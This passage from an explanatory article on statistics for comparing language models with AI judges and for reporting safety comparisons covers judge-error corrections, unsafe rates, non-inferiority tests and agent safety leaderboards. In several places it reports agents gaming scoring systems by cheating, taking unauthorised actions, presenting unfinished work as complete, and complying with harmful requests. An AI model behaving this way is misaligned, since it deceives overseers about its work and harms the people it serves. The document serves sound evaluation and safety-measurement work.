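The second line is the Rogan–Gladen formula, published in 1978 to correct for imperfect diagnostic tests. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) notes that the formula assumes the judge does better than random guessing. If the judge is only slightly better, the denominator is close to zero, and small errors in the other numbers cause large errors in the estimate.

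Having to estimate two error rates adds a lot of uncertainty. Suppose sensitivity and specificity are both 80%, and people have labelled 100 pairs, preferring A on 70. Even with unlimited verdicts from the AI judge, the interval is plus or minus 13 points, compared with plus or minus 9 from the 100 human labels alone. By Lee and colleagues' formula, a judge with equal error rates has to be right about 85% of the time for this method to give a narrower interval than the labels alone. None of the seven AI judges they tested on Arena comparisons was good enough, although GPT-4.1-mini was on AlpacaEval.

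The correction matters most when the outcome is rare. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), GPT-5.4 judged whether two reviewers had made the same criticism of a paper, with a sensitivity of 87.1% and a specificity of 96.8%. The formula hardly changes an observed rate of 20%, but it lowers an observed rate of 6% to 3.3%, because just over half of the apparent matches at that rate are false positives.

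### Error that favours one model

Suppose a judge's sensitivity is 90% and its specificity is 70%. If the two models are equally good, the judge gives A a win rate of 60%. Collecting more verdicts doesn't correct this error. With 10,000 verdicts, the interval would run from 59% to 61% and exclude the true value of 50%.

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports errors like this in a comparison of AI judges with human votes from Arena. GPT-5.2 picked Claude Opus 4 over Qwen3-235B in 64% of the cases where the human had picked Claude, and in 50% of those where the human had picked Qwen. Claude's win rate among human voters was 45%, but these error rates imply about 56% with GPT-5.2 as the judge, which puts the wrong model ahead. Across repeated random subsets of the data, the 90% interval around the AI judge's win rate never contained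 the human win rate.

An AI judge may favour an answer because of its position or length, or because a related model wrote it. GDPval offers suggestive evidence about related models. Patwardhan and colleagues found that their GPT-5-based grader agreed less with human experts about work by capable OpenAI models. Experts also agree less with each other about strong models, whose work is harder to tell from a professional's. But the grader came closest to the experts' own level of agreement on models from other companies, so this difficulty probably isn't the whole explanation. We can't tell from agreement figures alone whether the grader's errors favoured OpenAI.

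### Why agreement is not accuracy

On GDPval, two human experts agreed 71% of the time, and the automated grader agreed with an expert 66% of the time. These rates measure agreement rather than accuracy. In the 34% of cases where the grader and an expert disagreed, the error may be the expert's.

If every pair has a correct verdict and two judges make independent errors at rates e and g, then:

agreement = (1 − e)(1 − g) + eg

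If two experts have the same error rate and agree 71% of the time, the formula gives each an error rate of about 18%. Using that 18% with the 66% agreement for the automated grader gives the grader an error rate of about 25%. That would halve every margin over 50%, so a true win rate of 60% would look like 55%.

These figures are rough because judges' errors often aren't independent. Two judges who are both swayed by confident writing will make the same mistakes, so their agreement overstates their accuracy. Nine AI judges in Kohli's study shared enough errors that together they were about as informative as two independent judges.

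Ties also make agreement rates harder to interpret. Patwardhan and colleagues count half an agreement when one grader calls a tie and the other picks a winner. If experts call 20% of comparisons ties, a grader that calls every comparison a tie will score 60% agreement, although its verdicts are useless for comparing models.

### Running both orders

The easiest bias to deal with is position, because the evaluator can run each pair in both orders and average the two verdicts.

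Judging each pair in both orders removes the advantage that position gives either model, but it doesn't make the judge more accurate. Suppose a judge picks the first answer without reading in 20% of cases and is otherwise always right. If A's true win rate is 70%, its observed win rate is 76% when it comes first and 56% when it comes second. The average is 66%, which is closer to 50% than the true rate and is the same as for a judge with a random error rate of 10%.

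Swapping the order of the answers also doesn't remove biases related to answer length or model family, because neither changes with position. Arena can estimate some biases from its votes and subtract them, but an analyst has to know which biases to include.

### Correcting a cheap judge with trusted labels

A more general remedy is to measure the judge's bias directly, whatever causes it:

1. Get the cheap judge's verdict on every pair.
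2. Draw a small random sample of the pairs and ask trusted judges, usually people, for their verdicts.
3. On that sample, subtract the trusted win rate from the cheap judge's. The result estimates the cheap judge's bias.
4. Subtract this bias from the cheap judge's win rate on the remaining pairs.

Suppose an automated judge gives A a win rate of 66% on 5,000 pairs. On another 200 pairs, judged by both the automated judge and people, the judge gives A 65% and people give A 58%. The judge's estimated bias is 7 points, and subtracting that from 66% gives a corrected win rate of 59%.

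The precision depends on how often the cheap judge and the people disagree. The human verdicts alone give a 95% interval of plus or minus 6.8 points. Adding the 5,000 cheap verdicts narrows it to plus or minus 4.5 points if the judge and the people disagree on 10% of the 200 pairs, but widens it slightly, to plus or minus 7.0, if they disagree on 25%.

A tuned version avoids this by giving the cheap judge less weight when it is unreliable:

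estimate = trusted win rate + λ × (cheap win rate on the remaining pairs − cheap win rate on the sample)

Setting λ to 1 gives the original method, and setting it to 0 ignores the cheap judge. With 25% disagreement, the best λ is about 0.48, which narrows the interval to plus or minus 6.0. The 5,000 cheap verdicts then narrow the interval as much as about 57 extra human verdicts would.

Statisticians call this approach *prediction-powered inference*. Chatzi, Straitouri and colleagues (2024), in *Prediction-Powered Ranking of Large Language Models*, first used it to give each language model a range of plausible ranks. For 12 models from Arena, they compared rankings by AI judges with a baseline ranking based on 6,336 human verdicts. With GPT-4 as the only judge, the most likely rank was wrong for 7 of the 12 models, including the top two. After correction with 990 human verdicts, it was wrong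 for 3. The uncorrected ranges were narrower, so GPT-4's ranking looked more certain even though it was less accurate. When the AI judge was the weaker GPT-3.5, the corrected ranking was no better than one from the 990 human verdicts alone.

Chen and colleagues tested several corrections on their Arena data, using a random 10% of the human votes as trusted labels. The tuned method's 90% intervals contained the human win rate about as often as they should and were 27 to 30 points wide. The Rogan–Gladen intervals were almost useless, at 76 to 96 points wide. Each comparison had 41 to 49 trusted votes, and the ordinary formula applied to those votes alone would give narrower intervals, of 23 to 26 points. So the tuned method removed the bias, but the AI judges don't seem to have added any precision.

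Sood instead uses the gap between the cheap judge's scores for the two answers. On the trusted sample, the analyst fits a curve that converts each gap into a probability that A wins, then averages these probabilities over all the prompts. In Sood's data, where scores run from 0 to 1, a gap of 0.1 becomes a 60% chance that A wins and a gap of 0.5 becomes 89%. This method assumes that the curve holds for the remaining prompts and that the reference is right. Sood's reference was GPT-5 rather than people. The curve also turns equal scores into 50%, so it can't fully correct a judge that scores one model too generously.

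The analyst can also choose which pairs to label, as long as each pair's chance of selection is known and the estimate adjusts for it. Frauen and colleagues derive the best selection policy for their method. This policy labels more of the pairs where people's verdicts are hard to predict. In a simulation, the average squared error of Borda scores was 0.130 with the policy and 0.141 without it, a difference well within the simulation's uncertainty.

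### Reusing old labels

Prediction-powered inference assumes that the trusted sample resembles the remaining pairs. If the trusted labels come from an older test where A won more often, the estimated bias may be wrong. Lee and colleagues therefore prefer the Rogan–Gladen formula, which still works when the share of A's wins changes, provided that the judge's sensitivity and specificity stay the same.

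A judge's error rates may change with the models it judges. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, measured how well AI judges could tell right answers from wrong ones on MMLU-Pro, using sensitivity plus specificity minus one, which is 0 for guessing and 1 for a perfect judge. On biology questions, Mistral Large scored 0.38 when it judged answers by Qwen 2.5 7B but only 0.09 for answers by Gemma 3 12B. In one comparison, using the same error rates for both models reversed the result, and the entire interval favored the worse model.

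Fiedler's main experiments concern accuracy, but the same formula applies to win rates. In Chen and colleagues' data, GPT-5.2 scored 0.46 on Claude against Gemini 2.5 Pro and 0.14 on Claude against Qwen, though both figures come from fewer than 50 votes. An evaluator should therefore collect some trusted labels for each pair of models and report the judge's error rates separately for each pair.

### Weighting judges by reliability

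With a panel of judges and no trusted labels, an analyst can try to work out from the verdicts which judges are reliable. Xu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge-Aware Ranking Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models without Ground Truth*, add one number per judge to the Bradley–Terry model:

log-odds that judge k prefers A to B = γₖ × (u_A − u_B)

If A leads by one unit, a judge with γ = 2 prefers A 88% of the time, and one with γ = 0.5 prefers A 62% of the time. A judge with γ near zero chooses almost at random and has almost no influence on the fit. The fitting procedure estimates the strengths and the γs together, giving a high γ to judges whose verdicts consistently agree with the resulting ranking.

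Xu and colleagues tried this on early Arena data with ten AI judges. Compared with equal weights, weighting the judges raised the rank correlation with the human ranking from 0.970 to 0.996 and moved GPT-4 from third to first. In a panel of six weak judges and two strong ones, weighting raised the correlation with a reference ranking from 0.83 to 0.92. This second test favours the method because the reference was also a weighted fit, made using the full data.

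They also report that weighting made the intervals 13.5% narrower on a set of 45 models, though the average widths they give, 0.211 and 0.185, imply 12%. The narrowing is hard to interpret because the two fits can use different units. On the Arena data, the weighted strengths span 1.31 units from best to worst and the unweighted ones span 1.93, so narrower intervals don't necessarily mean more precise rankings.

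The estimated gap in strength between two models depends on how the analyst sets the scale, because only the product of γ and the gap affects the predictions. Xu and colleagues set the scale by making the geometric mean of the γs equal 1. The worst judge in the mixed panel had a γ of 0.046. Leaving it out would increase every gap between models by about 55%, although the predictions for the other judges would barely change. Analysts should therefore convert a lead from such a fit into a win rate for a named judge.

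The method also assumes that judges' errors are independent. If most of the panel prefers long answers, the fit will treat that preference as quality and give a low weight to the few judges who ignore length. Xu and colleagues say that γ measures how sharply a judge distinguishes models along the fitted ranking, not whether the judge is correct.

### When judges want different things

Measuring judge error assumes that there is a correct verdict. Lee and colleagues explicitly assume that people either don't disagree or have an agreed procedure for settling their disagreements. That is reasonable for a question about a safe dose, but often not for a request for a birthday poem.

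Suppose 60% of people prefer A's short answers, 40% prefer B's long ones, and each person always gives the same verdict. Two people chosen at random agree 52% of the time. An analyst who mistook their disagreement for random error would conclude that each person is wrong 40% of the time. Inverting the formula would then raise A's estimated win rate from 60% to 100%, although nobody made a mistake. Weighting judges by reliability would cause a similar problem, because it would treat the minority as unable to tell good answers from bad.

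In this situation, it makes sense to estimate the share of the intended users who prefer A. Prediction-powered inference can still do this if the trusted labels come from a random sample of both those users and the prompts. An evaluator who can identify the groups can also report a win rate for each.

Having the same judges repeat some comparisons helps to separate noise from differences in values. A judge who changes verdicts on the same pair is inconsistent, while two judges who each stick to opposite verdicts probably have different standards, or at least different stable biases. GDPval's experts considered style and aesthetics as well as correctness, so some of their 29% disagreement presumably reflects taste. To that extent, the 18% error rate calculated above overstates how often they were wrong.

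## What a safety comparison should report

Safety failures are usually rare, and some matter far more than others. Even with a perfect judge, a win rate can therefore hide how often each model is unsafe and how bad its worst answers are. Those are the things a buyer or regulator most wants to know.

### Two thousand harmful requests

Suppose an evaluator sends 2,000 harmful requests to models A and B, and a reliable judge marks each answer as safe or unsafe:

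| | B safe | B unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| **A safe** | 1,960 | 28 |
| **A unsafe** | 10 | 2 |

If the safe answer wins whenever only one answer is safe, A wins 28 comparisons, loses 10 and ties 1,962. An analyst could summarise this in several ways:

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| A's win rate, ties as half | 50.5% |
| A's win rate, ties dropped | 74% |
| Unsafe rates, A and B | 0.6% and 1.5% |
| Difference in unsafe rates | 0.9 points |
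| Ratio of unsafe rates | 2.5 |

To get an interval for the difference, score each request +1 if only B is unsafe, −1 if only A is, and 0 otherwise. The average score is 18/2,000, or 0.009, and the average square is 38/2,000, or 0.019. The standard error is then:

√((0.019 − 0.009²) / 2,000) = 0.0031

The 95% interval runs from 0.3 to 1.5 percentage points. The ratio is less certain, with an interval of about 1.3 to 4.7. The sign test gives a p-value of 0.005, so there is good evidence that A is safer on requests like these.

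The win rate of 50.5% makes the models look almost identical because nearly every comparison is a tie. If the evaluator added 8,000 easy requests that both models refuse, the win rate would fall to 50.1%.

Dropping the ties gives A a 74% win rate, which makes its advantage look large but doesn't show how rare the failures are. A's Elo lead is 3 points if ties count as half a win, 90 with Rao–Kupper and 179 with Davidson, so the size of the lead depends almost entirely on how ties are handled.

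None of these figures distinguishes a tie between two safe answers from a tie between two unsafe ones. Suppose both models had given unsafe answers to 200 of the requests they both handled safely. The unsafe rates would rise to 10.6% and 11.5%, but the 0.9-point difference between them would stay the same, as would every win rate and Elo lead.

The unsafe rates are the most useful numbers here. Over a million requests of this kind, we'd expect about 6,000 unsafe answers from A and 15,000 from B. But the rates also depend on the requests. Adding the 8,000 easy refusals would cut the rates from 0.6% and 1.5% to 0.12% and 0.3%, while their ratio would still be 2.5.

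### How bad the failures are

The table gives every unsafe answer the same weight. If three of A's 12 unsafe answers contained working instructions for a weapon and all 30 of B's were mildly rude, A would be the worse choice for many purposes.

GDPval shows how much the severity of a loss can vary. Patwardhan and colleagues took work by GPT-5 that had lost to a human expert's and asked other experts how bad it was. The most common rating was "acceptable but subpar", meaning the work was usable but the human's was stronger. About 29% of the ratings were "bad" or "catastrophic", including roughly 3% that were catastrophic. Catastrophic work was harmful or dangerously wrong, such as a wrong diagnosis or a recommendation to commit fraud. In another 23%, the expert thought GPT-5's work was better than the human's.

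A catastrophic loss and a merely subpar one count the same in a win rate. GPT-5 lost about 61% of its comparisons. If 3% of those losses were catastrophic, then about 1.8% of all its work was catastrophic, or one task in 55. This estimate is rough because the experts didn't re-rate the work that won or tied. They also didn't rate the human experts' work for severity, so we can't tell whether GPT-5 made more catastrophic mistakes than people do.

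Patwardhan and colleagues acknowledge that their estimates of savings leave out the cost of such mistakes. An expert who tries GPT-5 once and redoes unsatisfactory work saves an average of about $55 per task, out of the $361 it costs to do the task alone. If the expert missed one in ten catastrophic mistakes, the missed ones would cancel that saving at an average cost of about $30,000 each, and a wrong diagnosis could plausibly cost that much.

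A comparison can include severity by averaging it, but many minor violations can produce the same average as a few severe ones. *ODCV-Bench*, which tests whether agents break rules under pressure to meet a target, has 40 scenarios and scores severity from 0 to 5. A model that scores 1 in every scenario has the same average severity as a model that scores 5 in eight scenarios and 0 in the rest. The benchmark therefore also reports the share of scenarios with a severity of at least 3, which is 0% for the first model and 20% for the second. Publishing the number of answers at each severity level is better still, because readers can then choose their own threshold.

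### When no failures are observed

A model with no unsafe answers in a test may still be unsafe sometimes. If its true unsafe rate is p, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent requests is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with the result makes this chance 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

This is often called the *rule of three*. It gives a one-sided 95% upper bound, so the two-sided Wilson interval reaches a little higher.

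Stanford AIMS's *HarmBench* describes a safety test of the same name with 400 requests. A model that handles all 400 safely could still have an unsafe rate of up to 0.75% on similar requests, which would be 750 unsafe answers a day if it received 100,000 of them daily. Showing that the rate is below one in a million would take about three million requests without a failure.

The bound also applies only to requests sent the same way as those in the test. The original HarmBench uses 16 kinds of attack to deliver its requests, but the results that Stanford AIMS lists come from sending the requests directly. A model with no failures on the direct requests could still have any failure rate under attack.

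Dividing a test into many categories weakens the evidence for each one. *Pressure Reveals Character* (2026) describes a test with 904 scenarios covering 37 behaviours, or about 24 per behaviour. Even if a model had no failures on one behaviour, the 95% upper confidence bound on its failure rate there would be about 12%.

Repeated runs don't make up for having few scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports results from the AI safety company Gray Swan, which tested how often agents cheat by fooling the scoring system. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of tests and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. A gap that large is hard to attribute to chance. But the test has only 25 scenarios, and Gray Swan ran each variant five times. The extra runs give a better estimate of how often a model cheats in these scenarios, but an agent that never cheated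 in them could still cheat in up to 11% of new ones.

### Showing that a model is no worse

Developers often want to show that a new version is at least as safe as the old one, but finding no significant difference between them doesn't show this.

Suppose each version is unsafe on five of 500 requests, with only one request in common. The observed difference is zero and the p-value is 1. But the versions differed on eight requests, so the standard error of the difference is √8 / 500, or 0.57 percentage points, and the 95% interval is ±1.1 points. If the old version's true rate is 1%, the new version could be unsafe twice as often.

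A *non-inferiority test* is the right way to support a claim of "no worse". The evaluator fixes a margin in advance, such as 0.3 points, and accepts the claim only if the whole interval for the increase in the unsafe rate lies below that margin. In this example the interval reaches 1.1 points, so the evaluator can't accept the claim.

For a 90% chance of passing when the versions really are equally safe, the number of independent requests needed is about:

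n = 10.5 × (share of requests where only one version is unsafe) / margin²

With a share of 1.6% and a margin of 0.3 points, the comparison needs about 18,700 requests. Doubling the margin cuts that to about 4,700. This gives developers a strong incentive to choose a wide margin, so they should have to justify their choice before seeing the results.

The margin should also be stated in terms of unsafe answers rather than win rates, because a win rate close to 50% can correspond to a large increase in failures. Here, a win rate of 48% would mean that the new version's unsafe rate is 4 points higher than the old one's. If the old rate were 1%, the new rate would be 5%, or five times as many failures.

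Even a sensible margin can let safety decline gradually. If the unsafe rate rises by 0.3 percentage points in each of ten successive versions, each version is within the margin of the one before, but the rate goes from 1% to 4%. Comparing every version with a fixed reference model prevents this.

A model can also be statistically significantly worse and still pass. If the interval for the increase runs from 0.02 to 0.18 points, the new version is almost certainly less safe, but by less than the margin. Statistics can't determine whether such a small decline is acceptable.

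### "Similarly safe" in the European Union

Under the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, a safety comparison can affect whether a model needs external evaluation. According to the Future of Life Institute's (2025) summary, companies that sign the Code must have independent external evaluators assess their models for systemic risk, unless a model is already proven comparably safe or they can't find qualified evaluators after reasonable efforts.

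A developer also doesn't have to publish a summary of its safety report for a model that qualifies as "similarly safe or safer", according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*. Wrongly classifying a model this way could therefore reduce both outside testing and public information about it.

The encyclopedia article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists comparable benchmark performance as part of the test for "similarly safe". "Comparable" could mean that the difference isn't statistically significant, which a developer could achieve by running a small test. Requiring a non-inferiority test with a stated margin would be much safer, and would fit the Code's own standards for rigorous evaluation, which include large enough samples and statistical power.

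Stanford AIMS marks HarmBench as saturated, which generally means that the best models score too close to the maximum for the test to separate them. Two models can look comparable on such a test even if one is much less safe on harder requests. A developer should therefore have to show that two models are similarly safe on tests hard enough for both to fail sometimes. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre describes current safety benchmarks as still in development and proposes combining them with thresholds for model capabilities.

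### Safety scores from real work

Arena, known for its pairwise votes, bases its main measure of agents' safety on real work sessions rather than on those votes. The measure, a leaderboard called the Alignment Index that Arena introduced on 8 October 2026, tracks failures such as taking unauthorised actions and presenting unfinished work as complete.

An evaluator can count these failures in a single session, without judging which of two agents was better. Arena's original method for ranking agents assigns models to sessions at random and compares each model's results with a baseline, usually the average over all the models. Random assignment prevents a model from looking unsafe merely because its users gave it riskier work.

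A score relative to a baseline doesn't show the level of risk. A model that takes unauthorised actions in 1% of sessions when the average is 3% has the same 2-percentage-point advantage as one at 21% when the average is 23%. If every model became more dangerous by the same amount, no relative score would change. A safety index that uses relative scores should therefore give each model's failure rate next to its score.

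A safety comparison should give models credit for avoiding mistakes. Two of Arena's other agent scores originally did not. Until 30 September, its steerability score measured only whether a model fixed a mistake after a user corrected it. Until 12 October, its score for recovering from command-line errors included only sessions where something had gone wrong.

Suppose one agent makes mistakes in 10 of 1,000 sessions and fixes five, while another makes mistakes in 200 and fixes 160. A score based only on recovery misleadingly favors the second agent, 80% to 50%, even though it leaves 40 mistakes unfixed and the first leaves five. Arena now evaluates steerability on every turn it can judge and errors on every command. A safety score should likewise use all sessions as its denominator, not just those where the agent did something wrong.

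Arena also scores alignment and ability in separate indexes. Its *Coding Index* (2026) combines task completion, praise and complaints, steerability and command-line reliability. Similarly, *New Paper* reports the safety of agents separately from their overall reliability score. If safety were included in the overall score, a model's good performance could offset its dangerous failures.

In December 2026, Arena published a second safety leaderboard, which does use absolute rates. According to 凤凰网科技's *首份AI智能体安全榜出炉* (2026), a Chinese news report, Arena took 735 harmful requests from real conversations and gave each one five times to each of 15 open-weight models, running as agents in a sandbox without internet access. Other AI models judged whether the agents had complied. On average, they complied in about 15% of runs, with rates ranging from 3.6% for Thinking Machines' Inkling 2 Small to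 44.2% for MiniMax M3.1 Flash.

When Arena counted a request as a failure if the agent complied in any of the five runs, the average rose to 28.8% and the rate for MiniMax M3.1 Flash rose to 68.3%. The report describes this as defences loosening under repeated requests, but the test had no follow-up questions from users, so the increase probably just comes from having five chances to fail.

The increase is smaller than chance alone would produce if all the requests were equally risky. If MiniMax's agent had an independent 44.2% chance of complying on each run, it would comply at least once on 95% of requests. It actually did so on 68.3%, which suggests that it reliably complies with some requests and reliably refuses others. A correlation of about 0.5 between runs on the same request would produce roughly this result, and would make the model's 3,675 runs about as informative as 1,200 independent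 ones.

The rate per run is useful for describing what happens when people ask once, while the rate over five runs is more relevant to a criminal who can keep trying. Arena hadn't yet tested closed models such as GPT or Claude, so neither rate shows how these models compare with them.

The results also show why evaluators have to define "unsafe" carefully. In 29.5% of cases, the agent acted before it refused, and if that action did harm, the refusal doesn't make the run safe.

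### When pairwise verdicts help

Counting failures works best when people can agree on what a failure is. That is hard for subtle manipulation, such as a sales assistant that makes a customer feel slightly guilty for not buying. Two reviewers may disagree about whether an answer is manipulative but still agree on which of two answers is pushier. In a direct comparison, reviewers also judge both models by the same standard, even if they become stricter over time, as Arena's voters did.

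Pairwise verdicts can also detect small differences with much less data than counts of answers that exceed a fixed level of harmfulness. Suppose the harmfulness of the two models' answers is independent and normally distributed with the same spread, and A's average is 0.28 standard deviations lower than B's. A's answer is then less harmful on 58% of requests, and about 420 comparisons give a 90% chance of detecting this. If the evaluator instead counts answers above a threshold that 1% of B's answers exceed, 0.45% of A's exceed it, and detecting that difference takes about 5,100 requests.

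This saving depends on A's lead being a constant shift. A model can give less harmful answers than its rival to ordinary requests and still give disastrous answers more often, and 420 comparisons would probably miss this. So pairwise verdicts are good evidence about everyday harms but not about rare disasters.

A judge asked which answer is "better" has to weigh safety against helpfulness, and different judges will weigh them differently. It's clearer to ask separately which answer is more harmful and which is more helpful. Evaluators should also test how often each model refuses harmless requests, because a model that refuses everything has an unsafe rate of zero.

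AI judges may be especially unreliable at comparing how manipulative two answers are. Tripathi and colleagues found that flattering or assertive wording often sways judges' direct comparisons, and a judge swayed by flattery may well prefer the more manipulative answer.

An evaluator can get an absolute unsafe rate from comparisons by using a fixed reference. For each request, experts first choose or write an answer that is only just acceptable. Judges then compare each model's answer with that reference, and a model's unsafe rate is the share of its answers judged more harmful. Judges still only have to compare two answers, but the rate depends on what the experts consider acceptable.

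### What to report

A comparison of two models' safety should include these eight things:

1. The estimand. Readers need to know which requests the result covers, whether the model was under attack, how many attempts it had and what counted as unsafe. Without this, they can't tell whether 1% is reassuring.

2. The number of requests where both models were safe, only A was unsafe, only B was unsafe, and both were. Every measure for models A and B at the start of this section comes from these four counts.

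3. Each model's unsafe rate. This is what matters to the people exposed to the risk. Ortin recommends the Wilson interval for pass/fail outcomes. For A it runs from 0.3% to 1.0%, and for B from 1.1% to 2.1%. If there were no failures, the upper bound should appear next to the zero.

4. The number of failures at each level of severity, with a description of the worst ones. The raters should assess both models' answers without knowing which model wrote them, since a severity rating for only one side can't support a comparison.

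5. An interval for the difference that allows for clusters. If the 2,000 requests were really 200 ideas with ten wordings each, and the differences had a correlation of 0.2 within each idea, the interval would widen from between 0.3 and 1.5 points to between −0.1 and 1.9. A's lead would no longer be significant.

6. The non-inferiority margin, if the claim is that one model is no worse. The report should explain why that many extra unsafe answers would be acceptable.

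7. Results for the worst groups of requests. An average can hide a serious weakness. Arena's agents complied with 18.9% of fraud requests but 11.6% of cyberattack requests, and the leaderboard *Behavioural AI Safety Evaluations* has a column for each model's weak spot. The evaluator should choose the groups in advance, because some will look bad by chance. If a model's true unsafe rate is 1% in all of 20 groups with 100 requests each, there is still about an 80% chance that at least one group will show 3% or more.

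8. Evidence that the judge can recognise unsafe answers. Overall accuracy isn't enough when failures are rare. A judge that catches 90% of unsafe answers and wrongly flags 1% of safe ones would report unsafe rates of about 1.5% for A and 2.3% for B, instead of 0.6% and 1.5%. B would seem 1.5 times as unsafe as A rather than 2.5 times. People can check all of the roughly 80 flagged answers in a few hours. To find out how many the judge misses, they should also give it a set of answers they already know to be unsafe, because a random sample of the unflagged ones would contain almost none.
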